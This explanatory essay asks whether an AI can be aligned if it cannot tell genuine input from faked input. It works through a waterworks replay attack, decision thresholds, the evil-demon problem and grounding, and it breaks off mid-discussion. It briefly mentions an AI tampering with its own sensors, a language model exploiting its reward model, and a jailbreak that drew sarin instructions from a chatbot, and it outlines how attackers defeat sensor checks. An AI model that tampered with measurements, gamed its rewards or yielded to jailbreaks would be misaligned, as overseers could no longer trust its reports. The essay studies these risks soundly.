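# Can an AI be aligned if it cannot tell true input from deceptive input?

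## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people they work for want. These systems learn about the world only through their inputs, such as sensor readings, documents, results from other programs and messages from users. Any of these can be false, sometimes deliberately. Some researchers and commentators hold that a system that cannot reject false input cannot be aligned, and often add that it needs a model of the world tied to sensors. Others hold that having the right values is a separate problem from having the right beliefs, so a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

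### A well-meant release of bad water

Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of its waterworks. Sensors measure contamination in the treatment tank, and the AI uses the readings to decide whether to open the valve that lets water into the mains. The town wants safe drinking water, and the AI is trying to supply it. An attacker breaks into the line between the sensors and the AI and records the readings while the water is clean. When a pollutant later gets into the tank, the attacker sends the AI the recording in place of the live readings. The recorded readings show clean water, so the AI opens the valve, and people fall ill.

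Security engineers call this a replay attack. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) describes a version in which the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later replays them while interfering with the plant. Recording and replaying the data requires no knowledge of how the plant works, according to *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012). A famous precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found that its earlier version recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and looped them to the plant's controller and its operators' screens. But Stuxnet also cut the legitimate control program off from the valves, so that program's decisions did not cause the damage. The town's case is closer to a threat that *Adversarial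 Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes for a water treatment testbed, in which the controller accepts false readings as true and keeps a pump running until the tank is empty, which can burn out the pump.

Whether the waterworks AI was aligned depends on which of two meanings the word has. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the narrower one in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. His example is an assistant who buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".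 In this sense, the waterworks AI was aligned when it opened the valve. Knowing about the attack would have made it better at operating the waterworks, but not more aligned.

The forum thread *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* contrasts intent alignment with outcome alignment, which depends on whether the AI's effects match what is good. By that definition, the AI was not aligned on the night of the attack. The thread reasonably treats intent alignment as the cleaner category and outcome alignment as closer to what people ultimately care about. But outcome alignment makes it hard to distinguish work on alignment from work on making systems more capable, since a better contamination sensor would count as progress on both.

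An AI with bad aims can also produce a good outcome. Suppose an AI wants to poison the town but has been misled about which tank holds the pollutant. It opens the wrong valve and delivers clean water, but nobody who knew the facts would leave it in charge.

BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment* warns that the subject has no agreed vocabulary, so this report defines its terms. A system's principals are the people it acts for. It is intent-aligned if it tries to do what they want, given what it believes, and outcome-aligned if what it does is in fact good by their standards. Both definitions can be hard to apply. Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI, and that its intention can't simply be inferred from the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't try to maximise it. Outcome alignment depends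 on what counts as the system. The AI alone responded sensibly to the input it received, but the town's whole installation, including the sensors and the line the attacker broke into, did not do what its designers wanted, whatever the AI was trying to do.

### Beliefs and values at the valve

An observation is the input a system receives. For the waterworks AI, it is a series of low numbers, one per minute. The latent state is the actual condition of the world behind the observation, here the amount of pollutant in the tank. The AI never observes the latent state directly and must infer it.

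To infer it, the AI uses a world model, its internal account of what the world is like and how it responds to actions. The waterworks AI's model would include the expectations that a pollutant raises the readings and that water passing the valve reaches people's kitchens. Researchers use the term in at least two ways. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) uses it for something explicit, a persistent, stable, updatable internal representation of some set of entities, like a video game's record of its characters and where they are. He contrasts this with a looser notion, a function that predicts the next state of things from the current state and a choice of action. A model of the looser kind can work well for a long time even if its representation of the world has gaps. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an experiment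 by Harvard and MIT researchers with a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, whereas a model with a consistent internal street map could have rerouted.

A belief is what the system takes the latent state to be and how confident it is. A value is what the system is trying to bring about and how strongly it prefers that to the alternatives. Every decision depends on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the valve shut overnight causes the town 1 unit of harm and sending out contaminated water causes 1,000. An AI that weighs these harms as the town does will open the valve only if it puts the chance of contamination below 1 in 1,000. After reading the replayed data, it puts that chance at 1 in 10,000. The expected harm of opening the valve is then 0.1, less than the 1 unit from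 keeping it shut, so it opens the valve. A second AI knows that the water is contaminated but counts a poisoned town as only 0.5 units of harm. Because 0.5 is also less than 1, it opens the valve too. An observer at the waterworks would see the same action from both. An honest live reading would have led the first AI to keep the valve shut, but the second would still have opened it.

Epistemic reliability is the tendency to form true beliefs, with well-calibrated confidence, from the inputs a system receives, including faked ones. Calibration means that on the nights when the AI is 99% sure the water is clean, it is clean about 99 times in 100. Reliability depends on a system's track record, so one successful attack does not show that the system lacks it. Reliability also requires a system to accept real inputs as well as reject faked ones. An AI that treated every low reading as a forgery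 would never fall for a replay, but it would also reject accurate readings and leave the town without water.

### Where beliefs and values come from in training

The waterworks AI might well be a language model, like those behind today's chatbots, with access to the plant's controls. Such a model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, and it gets both its beliefs and its values from training. In the first stage, the model predicts enormous amounts of text piece by piece, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the settings to make the piece that actually came next more likely. The training signal is the text itself, so the model gets credit for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, something scores the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring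 behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model trained to imitate them (a reward model), or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The person or system that assigns the scores is called the overseer. An overseer can only score what it observes, and what scores well may differ from what the developer wanted. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a language model trained against a fixed reward model, which it eventually learns to exploit by using high-scoring words like "wedding" and "family."

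### Four ways to a false picture

Deceptive input is an observation that someone, or the system itself, has arranged to suggest a false latent state. It differs from a broken sensor's false readings because the falsehood is chosen for its effect. Accidental false readings can also be deadly. Faulty sensors led a flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX to push down the noses of two airliners, and more than 300 people died.

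An attacker who tampers with a system's sensors is the obvious source of deceptive input. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) recommends defending the system's whole learned model of its surroundings, because an adversary can manipulate the sensors that update it, poison the data used to build it or corrupt the simulation in which developers train and certify it.

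Developers also deceive their own systems, for good reasons. Before putting an AI in charge of the waterworks, a careful company would test it on a simulated plant, staging a contamination to see how it responds. If the AI takes the simulated readings at face value, it believes something false, but the test is informative. But an AI that learns to suspect tests may mistake a real contamination for a staged one.

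Corrupted training data introduces errors into the AI's world model before the AI reads any sensor. Suppose someone adds falsified records to the training set that always label a certain pesticide's signature "harmless." The AI would then misread that signature even if every later sensor reading were genuine.

The last source is the system's own tampering. An AI that controls a waterworks could recalibrate its sensors, or run clean water past the probe while the tank stays dirty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of alignment, explains in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* how this could happen without anybody planning it. If a system chooses actions by predicting which will lead to good-looking measurements, and corrupting the measurements is easier than achieving the goal, its search may settle on corrupting them. The people reading the display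 would then be deceived, and the AI might be too.

### Unable to tell, or just bad at telling

A system can be fooled by false input for two different reasons. Sometimes the input carries some trace of its falsity and the system misses it, though a more capable system, or the same one with a better method, would have caught it. In other cases the true and false situations produce exactly the same observations, so no amount of intelligence applied to those observations can tell them apart, even in principle.

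Work on industrial sensors has examples close to both deception that a system could detect but doesn't and deception that it can't detect even in principle. Every sensor has a slight noise of its own, and *NoiSense* (2017) presents a method that uses this noise as a fingerprint. An attacker who alters the readings also alters the noise, so the method can expose the forgery, and a plant that doesn't check the noise will miss a forgery it could have detected. A replay may still get through, because the recording includes the noise. But whether deception is undetectable in principle always depends on which observations are available. The attacker in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* can replay only the channels it has recorded, so one sensor out of its reach might reveal the attack. A more ambitious attacker can also try to fake the plant's reactions. *Design and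 Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes an attacker that estimates how the plant behaves and predicts its response to the attacker's own interference.

ARC worries about an intermediate case, where the difference exists but no feasible computation can find it. It illustrates this with the Fermat test, which tests whether a number *n* is prime by picking a smaller number *a* and checking whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes always pass, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who had only the Fermat test would mistake 561 for a prime no matter how often they ran it. Better tests exist for primes, and ARC has no proven example of two mechanisms that cannot be told apart efficiently. But if an AI's ability to predict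 its sensors worked like the Fermat test, the AI might plan actions that tamper with the sensors and in some sense not know that it had. ARC notes that this might not count as an alignment failure, depending on how one defines "knowledge" and "intent," but advises against taking much comfort in that while the words remain so vague.

### The dependence claim and the separateness claim

According to the dependence claim, a system cannot be aligned unless it is epistemically reliable. Luck aside, this is close to a truism about outcome alignment. The claim's strongest form is about intent. To try to give a town safe water, an AI needs internal representations of water, people and harm that track those things well enough for "safe" to pick out safe water. If the tracking is bad enough, the AI can no longer be described as well-meaning but mistaken, only as a machine responding to numbers. Christiano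 grants a small part of this when he says that at very low capabilities it becomes hard to talk about alignment at all, for example if an assistant cannot recognise the person it is meant to help. Another argument for the claim is about control. An AI that believes whatever it receives will do anything that whoever controls its inputs can make look like a good idea, so anyone who gains control of those inputs can exploit its good intentions.

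Marcus made a version of the claim in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), where he said of language models, "You can't really align them," and noted that they lack world models. His 2025 essay gives an example. Anthropic's Claude had instructions not to help with chemical weapons, but the researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple trick got it to produce pages on making sarin. Marcus thinks Claude could not connect the words of its instructions to a model of human biology or of its own conversation. That may be right, but the episode doesn't establish it. A model could understand what sarin does and still give the recipe because training had left the rule weaker than the habit of complying, in which case the problem would be its values. Marcus's other examples come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced.

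People find the dependence claim attractive because they judge machines by what they do. The AI's good intentions won't console anyone who drank the water. The claim also appeals to engineers because they can build and test sensors and world models.

The separateness claim is that epistemic reliability neither produces good values nor is part of having them. If the would-be poisoner from earlier had a perfect detector of false readings, it would find the right tank. Its values would be no better, and the town would be worse off. If the well-meaning AI's sensor line were cut, it would lose its knowledge of the tank but care about the town as much as before, and it would very likely keep the valve shut. *Making alignment a law of the universe* makes the same distinction, treating capabilities as the means of completing tasks and alignment as having the right goals. It adds that alignment "is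 not self-correcting," which leads to the asymmetry claim that reality corrects false beliefs through failed predictions but does not correct wrong values.

This view fits how people judge one another. A nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug in good faith has made a terrible mistake, but few people would say she wished the patient harm. The view also suits how some researchers want to divide the work. Christiano prefers his narrow definition partly because he expects the problems it leaves out to be less urgent and to need quite different techniques. A defender of separateness can accept everything the other side says about outcomes, including that a gullible AI makes a waterworks dangerous. The two sides still disagree about whether an AI can have a goal about the water if it has no reliable way of finding out about the water.

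## What a system can do when true and false inputs look the same

On the night of the attack, the waterworks AI received the same numbers it would have received if the water had been clean. The argument that no system can respond correctly in both cases is easy to mistake for a stronger one.

### The argument from indistinguishability

The AI's actions depend on its observations, including anything it remembers, and perhaps on some internal randomness, like a simulated coin toss. The contents of the tank can influence its choice only through those observations. Suppose two latent states, a clean tank with a live reading and a polluted tank with a replayed one, give the AI exactly the same observations. The AI will then act the same way in both, or, if it tosses a coin, choose each action with the same odds. But the town wants the valve open in one case and shut in the other, so the AI must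 go wrong in at least one of them. This is true whatever the AI's values are, so no system is outcome-aligned in every possible world.

Choosing at random makes the AI less likely to err in one case only by making it more likely to err in the other. If it opens the valve 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of being right when the tank is clean and a 30% chance when the tank is polluted. The two figures always add up to 100%, so the lower one can't exceed 50%. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that when *k* situations look alike and each needs a different response, no policy can guarantee better than a 1 in *k* chance of being right. For example, an operator whose dashboard looks the same in ten emergencies, each needing a different response, can guarantee no more than a 10% chance.

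The premise that the right actions differ needs the most care. Heng states that a policy can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation, all the worlds that could have produced it share at least one valid action. If the policy never errs, the action it picks for an observation must be valid in every world that could have produced that observation, so those worlds share a valid action. Conversely, if they share one, the policy can pick it. Whether the clean tank and the polluted tank share a valid action depends on what the town counts as valid. They share none if the town accepts only the best action. But if the town requires only that nobody gets poisoned, keeping the valve shut is valid for both, and the AI can meet that standard without learning which tank it has.

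More reasoning doesn't help a model distinguish situations that produce the same input. Heng, who works at the company Tote AI, tested this with 40 tasks in which three teams make, undo and redo changes to a shared setting, and a language model must say which version is current. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three different histories produced the same log, and the model solved between 12 and 17 tasks, where guessing would give about 13. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not raise the score significantly above chance, but adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought it back to 40. This result was almost inevitable, since the log didn't contain the information needed to identify the current version. It is still a useful answer to anyone who expects a smarter model, or a group of models, to detect a perfect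 fake.

The argument applies equally to people. If the town replaced the AI with its best engineer, she would see the same numbers and open the same valve. If alignment required good outcomes in every possible world, as this form of the dependence claim says, no person has ever been aligned and no agent could be. A defender of the claim could more reasonably require that the system rarely be fooled in the worlds it is likely to meet. The argument doesn't address that requirement, because it doesn't establish how likely the look-alike worlds are. It also doesn't excuse a system that falls for fakes it could have caught, as current language models often do.

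### When to open the valve

Since the AI can't tell a faked reading from a true one, it has to act on how likely a fake is. Suppose, with a new set of invented numbers, that releasing the water is worth +1 to the town if the water is clean and −100 if the clean reading is a fake that hides a pollutant. Holding the water back is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the reading is a fake, the expected value of releasing is

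(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*.

Releasing is worth more than zero only if *p*, the chance of faking, is below 1/101, or slightly under 1%. At a 1% chance, releasing is worth −0.01, so the AI should hold. At 0.1%, it is worth about 0.90, so the AI should release. The two cases differ only in the AI's estimate of how common attacks are, not in its values or the reading on the screen.

An AI that opens the valve when the chance of a fake is 0.1% will poison the town about once in every 1,000 such nights. By the town's own numbers, those 1,000 nights are worth 999 − 100 = 899 in total, compared with 0 if the valve stays shut. If the townspeople find this hard to accept, the most likely explanation is that they think a poisoning is worse than −100. At −10,000, the AI should open the valve only if the chance of a fake is below 1 in 10,001.

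### Asking a second source

The AI can do better if it can get another observation. Suppose a separate check always confirms clean water as clean, and someone faking the main reading defeats the check one time in ten. If fakes occur 1% of the time, 990 out of 1,000 clean-looking readings are true, and the check confirms all of them. The other ten are fakes, and the check wrongly confirms one. A confirmed reading is therefore a fake about one time in 991, or 0.1%, well below the threshold. The plan "release if confirmed, otherwise hold" has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.89 per night, compared with at most 0 without the check.

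But if one attacker controls both channels, all ten fakes pass the check. The chance of a fake stays at 1%, so the plan is worth −0.01 and the AI should hold, as if it had never checked. The table adds two cases in which fakes are more common.

| Chance of a fake before checking | Check | Chance of a fake after confirmation | Value of "release if confirmed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One independent check | 0.1% | 0.89 |
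| 1% | One check in the same attacker's hands | 1% | −0.01 |
| 10% | One independent check | 1.1% | −0.10 |
| 10% | Two checks, independent of each other | 0.1% | 0.80 |

A check that is good enough for a town that is rarely attacked is inadequate for one that is attacked often. There, the system should keep the valve shut even when the check confirms a reading. A second check solves this problem only if the attacker has to defeat it separately.

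It is hard to verify that two sources are independent. Two sensors may send their readings down the same cable, and two documents may both have copied a third. *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) assumes that an attacker can compromise every sensor. A second copy of the same AI looking at the same readings is not an independent check, because, as Heng proves, agents that only talk among themselves learn nothing that their combined observations did not already contain. A technician who collects a sample by hand can provide one, as long as the attacker hasn't compromised the technician. One honest yes-or-no answer is enough to distinguish two possibilities. If ten emergencies look alike and each needs a different response, three such answers can still leave the operator with no better than an even chance of choosing correctly in the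 worst case, and telling all ten apart takes four.

### Deceivers who learn

The AI can also get a new observation by acting. Suppose it raises the chlorine dose by a small random amount that should push the chlorine reading up by 3 units. A recording from last week won't show the rise, so the AI can detect the replay. Control engineers have proposed injecting secret signals of this kind into a plant to monitor it.

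*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) reports that an attacker who knows how the system works can get past this defence without knowing the signal. In the waterworks, suppose the attacker knows that their pollutant will lower the chlorine reading by 5 units. They stop playing the recording, let the live reading through and add 5 to it. This cancels the pollutant's effect on the reading but leaves the 3-unit rise from the AI's test, so the AI sees what it expected. The trick works only if the effects simply add up and the attacker has an accurate model of the plant. Real plants are messier, so the defence still makes an attack harder, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will detect one.

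The same doubt applies to the assumption that a faker defeats the second check one time in ten. That figure would come from experience with past attackers, who may not have known about the check. Once attackers know about it, their success rate will rise. With fakes at 1%, the plan "release if confirmed" is worth 0.99 minus the attackers' success rate. That is 0.89 when they succeed one time in ten, 0.49 when they succeed half the time and nothing when they succeed 99% of the time.

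How much this matters depends on the attacker. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls an attack undetectable if no monitor of a given type could detect it, and assumes attackers who cooperate, know everything about the system and have unlimited computing power. Engineers have good reason to study that worst case, but a town's enemies have limited time and money. A check that someone could in principle defeat can still be worth having against them, because it makes an attack take more time or money.

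### Getting the level of suspicion right

Calibrated caution can substitute for detection more than one might expect. An AI that can't tell which inputs are attacks can still decide whether to go ahead or hold back if it knows roughly how often attacks happen.

The system can learn something about how often fakes occur from its own history, because a successful attack makes people ill and the town finds out. If fakes occurred on 1% of nights, the town would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 nights without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So 300 nights without a fake are decent evidence that the rate is below the threshold.

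A patient attacker would also produce 300 quiet nights. *Secure Sensor Design Against Undetected Infiltration* (2018) gives the example of the Dragonfly malware, which got into control systems in the energy and pharmaceutical industries and operated there undetected for a long time. An attacker in that position can choose when to strike, and would prefer a night when the damage will be greatest.

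Suppose the town is full of visitors on 10 of every 1,000 nights, and a poisoning on one of those nights would count as a loss of 500 instead of 100. The attacker strikes once in the 1,000 nights, always on a crowded one. An AI that puts the chance of a fake at 0.1% every night is perfectly calibrated overall. It calculates that releasing on a crowded night is worth 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.50, so it releases. But the real chance of a fake on a crowded night is 10%, so releasing is worth 0.9 − 50, or −49.1. Over the 1,000 nights the AI scores 999 − 500 = 499, while an AI that held on all the crowded nights would have scored 990.

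The AI therefore has to be calibrated on the nights an attacker would choose, not just on average, and it will have seen few such nights. It makes more sense to save the most demanding checks for nights when an attacker would have more to gain than to raise the AI's estimate of an attack on those nights. Raising the estimate would keep the valve shut when the town is full and most needs water. With a 10% chance of a fake and a loss of 500, releasing after one confirmation is worth −4.1, but releasing after two independent confirmations is worth 0.4.

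Attackers can also exploit a suspicious AI by leaving signs of tampering without touching the water, so that the AI shuts off the supply. Whether that hurts the town depends on how well it can manage without the water.

### Having something safe to do

So far, we have assumed that holding does no harm beyond losing the benefit of releasing. This assumption protects the AI from deception more than any of the others, because it gives the AI one action that is acceptable whether the reading is true or false.

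When fakes occur on 0.1% of nights, an AI that holds every night gives up about 0.90 a night, or 328 over a year. Heng describes a program that rejects every proposed action as "perfectly safe and perfectly useless," and defines two further properties that a good safeguard should have. A safeguard makes progress if it accepts something whenever some action is valid, and it is complete if it accepts every valid action. The information available to a safeguard limits how far it can achieve these properties. Suppose a team of AI agents may run 20 commands in total, and the safeguard records only whether any are left. It can safely approve one command at a time, but not a request for five, because there might be only one left.

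A better fallback lets an AI be more cautious while giving up less. Suppose the waterworks has a reserve tank of water that technicians tested by hand, and supplying the town from it is worth 0.8 whatever is in the main tank. The AI should then open the main valve only if 1 − 101*p* is greater than 0.8, which requires the chance of a fake to be below about 0.2%. That limit is a fifth of the earlier one, but the town still gets water when the AI keeps the main valve closed.

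But the reserve tank eventually runs dry. If the hospital and the fire brigade are then without water, holding might be worth −50. The AI should now release whenever 1 − 101*p* is greater than −50, which means whenever the chance of a fake is below 51/101, or about 50%. A well-meaning AI with accurate beliefs should therefore send out water that it thinks is almost as likely as not to be poisoned. An attacker who can spread enough false alarms to drain the reserve can put the AI in this position before faking any readings. Some systems are in this position from the start. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air while its computer checks whether the sensor readings are real.

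### The philosophers' demon

René Descartes had the same worry about his own senses. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he noted that no certain sign separates waking from dreaming, then imagined a powerful demon deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and even his own hands were illusions. He resolved to withhold belief from anything he could doubt, so that the demon could not make him believe something false even if he could not detect the deception. He thought this was safe because his aim at the time was "not action but knowledge." The waterworks AI can also suspend judgement about the tank, but the valve is open or shut in the meantime, so suspending judgement may not be safe.

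Descartes used his demon to ask whether people can know anything about the world. In the 1980s, philosophers began using a similar demon to ask whether a thoroughly deceived person can still have justified beliefs. Lehrer and Cohen raised the problem in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (1983), and Cohen developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984). They were arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman had set out an influential version of the theory in 1979.

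Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* gives the standard case. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her. She can't discover this, and nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Most philosophers who discuss the case feel that Vicki is just as justified as Norma, since she has reasoned just as well from what seemed to be in front of her. But her way of forming beliefs is completely unreliable where she is. The new evil demon problem is that if she is justified anyway, justification doesn't require reliability.

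Some reliabilists deny that Vicki is justified. They think justification is supposed to lead reliably to the truth, and hers doesn't. According to Graham, they usually grant that she is rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes a difficulty with this reply, which is that anyone who faults her belief should be able to say where her reasoning went wrong, and it doesn't seem to have gone wrong anywhere. Reliabilists can answer that people sometimes do what they ought not to do through no fault of their own, and that the same might be true of what they believe.

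Goldman tried several ways of accommodating the intuition. In 1986 he suggested that a process justifies beliefs if it would be reliable in "normal worlds," meaning worlds that are broadly as people take the actual one to be. Vicki's perception meets that condition. But the proposal also implies that aliens who detect clairvoyance waves as accurately as humans detect light would have unjustified beliefs, because clairvoyance doesn't work in normal worlds. Two years later Goldman dropped the proposal and distinguished two kinds of justification. Strong justification requires a reliable process, while a belief is weakly justified if the process behind it is unreliable but the believer is blameless. The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected that the intuition is that Vicki is as justified as Norma, and Goldman had given them different kinds of justification.

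Ernest Sosa's solution was to judge Vicki's abilities by how reliable they are in the world of the person judging. People in the actual world can then call her beliefs justified, since perception is reliable here. Graham points out the awkward result that the aliens would be correct in calling their own clairvoyant beliefs justified, while humans would be correct in calling the same beliefs unjustified.

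Another version, by Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer, ties justification to a thinker's "home world," the environments that gave her thoughts their content. On this view, someone deceived from birth could not have had Norma's thoughts. Critics reply with the case of a person who lives normally for thirty years and whom the demon starts deceiving the day after her thirtieth birthday. She seems no less justified once the deception starts, though almost everything she now believes about her surroundings is false. Her situation is much closer to the waterworks than Vicki's is, because the AI learned what clean water looks like from genuine readings before the replay began.

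Graham thinks reliabilists can explain Vicki's case by looking at history. Perception has the function of producing true beliefs because it did so reliably in the conditions that shaped it, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood. When perception works as it should, it gives a belief a first grade of justification, even in a vat. Vicki lacks the higher grades, which require more. Graham thinks perception would justify nothing if it had never been reliable, even in the conditions that shaped it. Something similar could be true of the AI, if training on genuine readings had shaped how it interprets them. Its belief on the night of the attack would then have this first grade of justification and still be false.

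*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* gives a separate reply. It holds that evidence normally includes publicly known facts about the world, which a deceived thinker lacks, but is not limited to what a thinker knows. Deceived thinkers can therefore often be justified, though on less evidence than they think they have. On this view, the waterworks operators had weaker evidence on the night of the attack than on a night without one, even though the two logs were identical.

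Goldman had also argued, in work summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a perceiver can know something if she can tell it apart from all the *relevant* alternatives, and that a demon is too remote a possibility to count. An engineer thinks about the valve in a similar way. A replay attack is a remote possibility in a town that nobody wants to harm, but it becomes relevant once a neighbouring town is attacked.

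For alignment, the most useful point in this debate is that a thinker can handle its inputs well and still be unreliable in its current surroundings. An intruder who cuts into a cable several miles away can make the waterworks AI unreliable without changing anything inside it. If intent alignment depended on reliability in the AI's current surroundings, the intruder would also have ended the AI's intent alignment, which is very hard to believe. Whether a false belief excuses what an agent then does is a separate question about its values.

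### Deceiving an AI for its whole life

An AI could be put in Vicki's predicament more easily than a person could, because developers already control everything an AI receives during training and testing. Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether anyone could deceive an AI this way for its entire existence.

One participant argued that a capable AI in a simulation might well infer that there is an outside world whose inhabitants built the simulation. The AI would still run on a physical machine in the real world, and it would look for the simplest account that predicts its inputs well, which might include that outside world. The other participant replied that only errors in the simulation could reveal anything more specific. Any machine powerful enough to run the program would give the AI the same experiences, so without such errors the AI could learn only that the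 underlying reality supports computation.

The first participant answered that the AI could still work out what was likely, because most possible worlds would contain no simulated AIs, and those that did would probably also contain a civilisation that made them. But the participant admitted that this reasoning could fail. If the simulation had appeared without a cause in a universe with no civilisation, the AI would still be right to give that possibility a very low probability, but it would be wrong about its situation for as long as it existed.

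With this concession, the AI cannot be certain which world it is in if the simulation is flawless, because the indistinguishability argument then applies in full. It can still have sensible odds, as it does at the valve, and that is more important than certainty. The two participants never agreed, partly because they used "reality" in different senses.

Building a flawless simulation is much harder than replaying a sensor feed, because the simulation needs consistent answers to every question the AI might ask, for as long as the AI runs. A developer staging a contamination has to keep this up only for the length of a test. The waterworks attacker controls only one cable, so the hospital will still be calling about the water by morning.

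## What grounding is, and whether it takes sensors

Researchers use "grounding" for the connection between an AI's internal states and the world, which can be causal or semantic. In causal grounding, the things the system represents cause its inputs, and the system can test those things by acting. The waterworks AI has this kind of link to the tank as long as the sensor line carries true readings, because a pollutant raises the readings and a larger dose of chlorine shows up in them. Semantic grounding is what makes internal representations refer to things in the world. It makes the AI's state for "the tank is clean" about the tank, rather than just a pattern that engineers find convenient to read that way.

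A system can have either without the other. Suppose the AI's memory also holds the pump's temperature, and a pollutant makes the pump run hot by thickening the water. The temperature then depends on the pollutant, and the AI could test the connection by slowing the pump. But if the AI was never trained to use the temperature as a sign of pollution, the number doesn't mean "pollutant" to it. Now suppose the town keeps a copy of the AI on a disconnected computer, along with the plant's manuals. The copy's answers about tank 2 are still about tank 2, but nothing that happens in the tank tonight can affect the copy, and the copy has no way to check the tank.

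The replay attack cut the AI's causal link to the tank but not its semantic link. The AI's belief that the water was clean was still about the water in that tank, which is why the belief was false. If the AI's states referred to nothing, an attacker could still make it open the valve but could not deceive it about the tank.

### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem of semantic grounding. Much of the AI of his day manipulated symbols by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how such symbols could mean anything to the system itself and not just to the people reading its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more entries. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher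 it by drawing on their knowledge of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts. A person with no first language could not, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic machine was in that position.

Defenders of symbolic AI replied that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this skipped the hard part, picking out the things the symbols stand for. He proposed building symbols up from sensory input. The system first keeps copies of what objects project onto its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and uses them to judge how alike two inputs are. It then learns to filter the copies down to the features that distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, and attaches a name to the result. Names can then be combined, so a system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience could recognise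 its first zebra from the description "horse with stripes".

Harnad didn't think sensors were enough to give a machine's symbols meaning, though people sometimes cite him for the view that they are. A sensory copy of an object has what he calls "a purely causal connection" to the object, and means no more than the image in a camera does. He thought meaning arises only when grounded names combine into statements.

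His scheme also offers little protection against fakes. The filter keeps the features that separated horses from the other things the system met while learning, and he calls the result provisional. A horse with painted stripes would pass for a zebra unless the system had some experience of painted horses. The recorded readings at the waterworks passed for live ones in the same way.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

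Language models brought Harnad's question back, because many of them learn from text alone. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that such a system could not learn meaning. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a tree on land, so its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

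Bender and Koller expected the octopus to reveal its lack of understanding when a castaway asked about something concrete, like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and drop this part of the story. Without it, the thought experiment no longer predicts an observable failure and rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages would be meaningless even if they were always sensible.

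The octopus is also an impostor, and the people it deceives have eyes and hands and know what their words mean. They fall for it because the cable is their only channel to each other. The octopus could itself catch some lies. If one castaway reported in the morning that the only well on the island was dry and at noon that it had always been full, the second message would fit badly with the patterns in the earlier messages. The octopus might not need to know what a well is to spot the mismatch.

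### Reference from history and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the intuition about the octopus misleads people about language models. They call the new version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because these models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by grounding. The first four tie a representation to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, or to a store of facts. These all link one representation to another, so they don't explain how any representation connects to the world. Only the fifth, referential grounding, links a representation to the thing it represents, which is semantic grounding in the sense used here.

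Their account of reference has two conditions. First, the internal state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough, because a representation must be able to be wrong, and smoke can't misrepresent fire. The second condition is that evolution or learning selected the state because it carried that information, which gives the state a function it can fail to perform. For example, certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so when one fires with no edge present, it misrepresents the scene.

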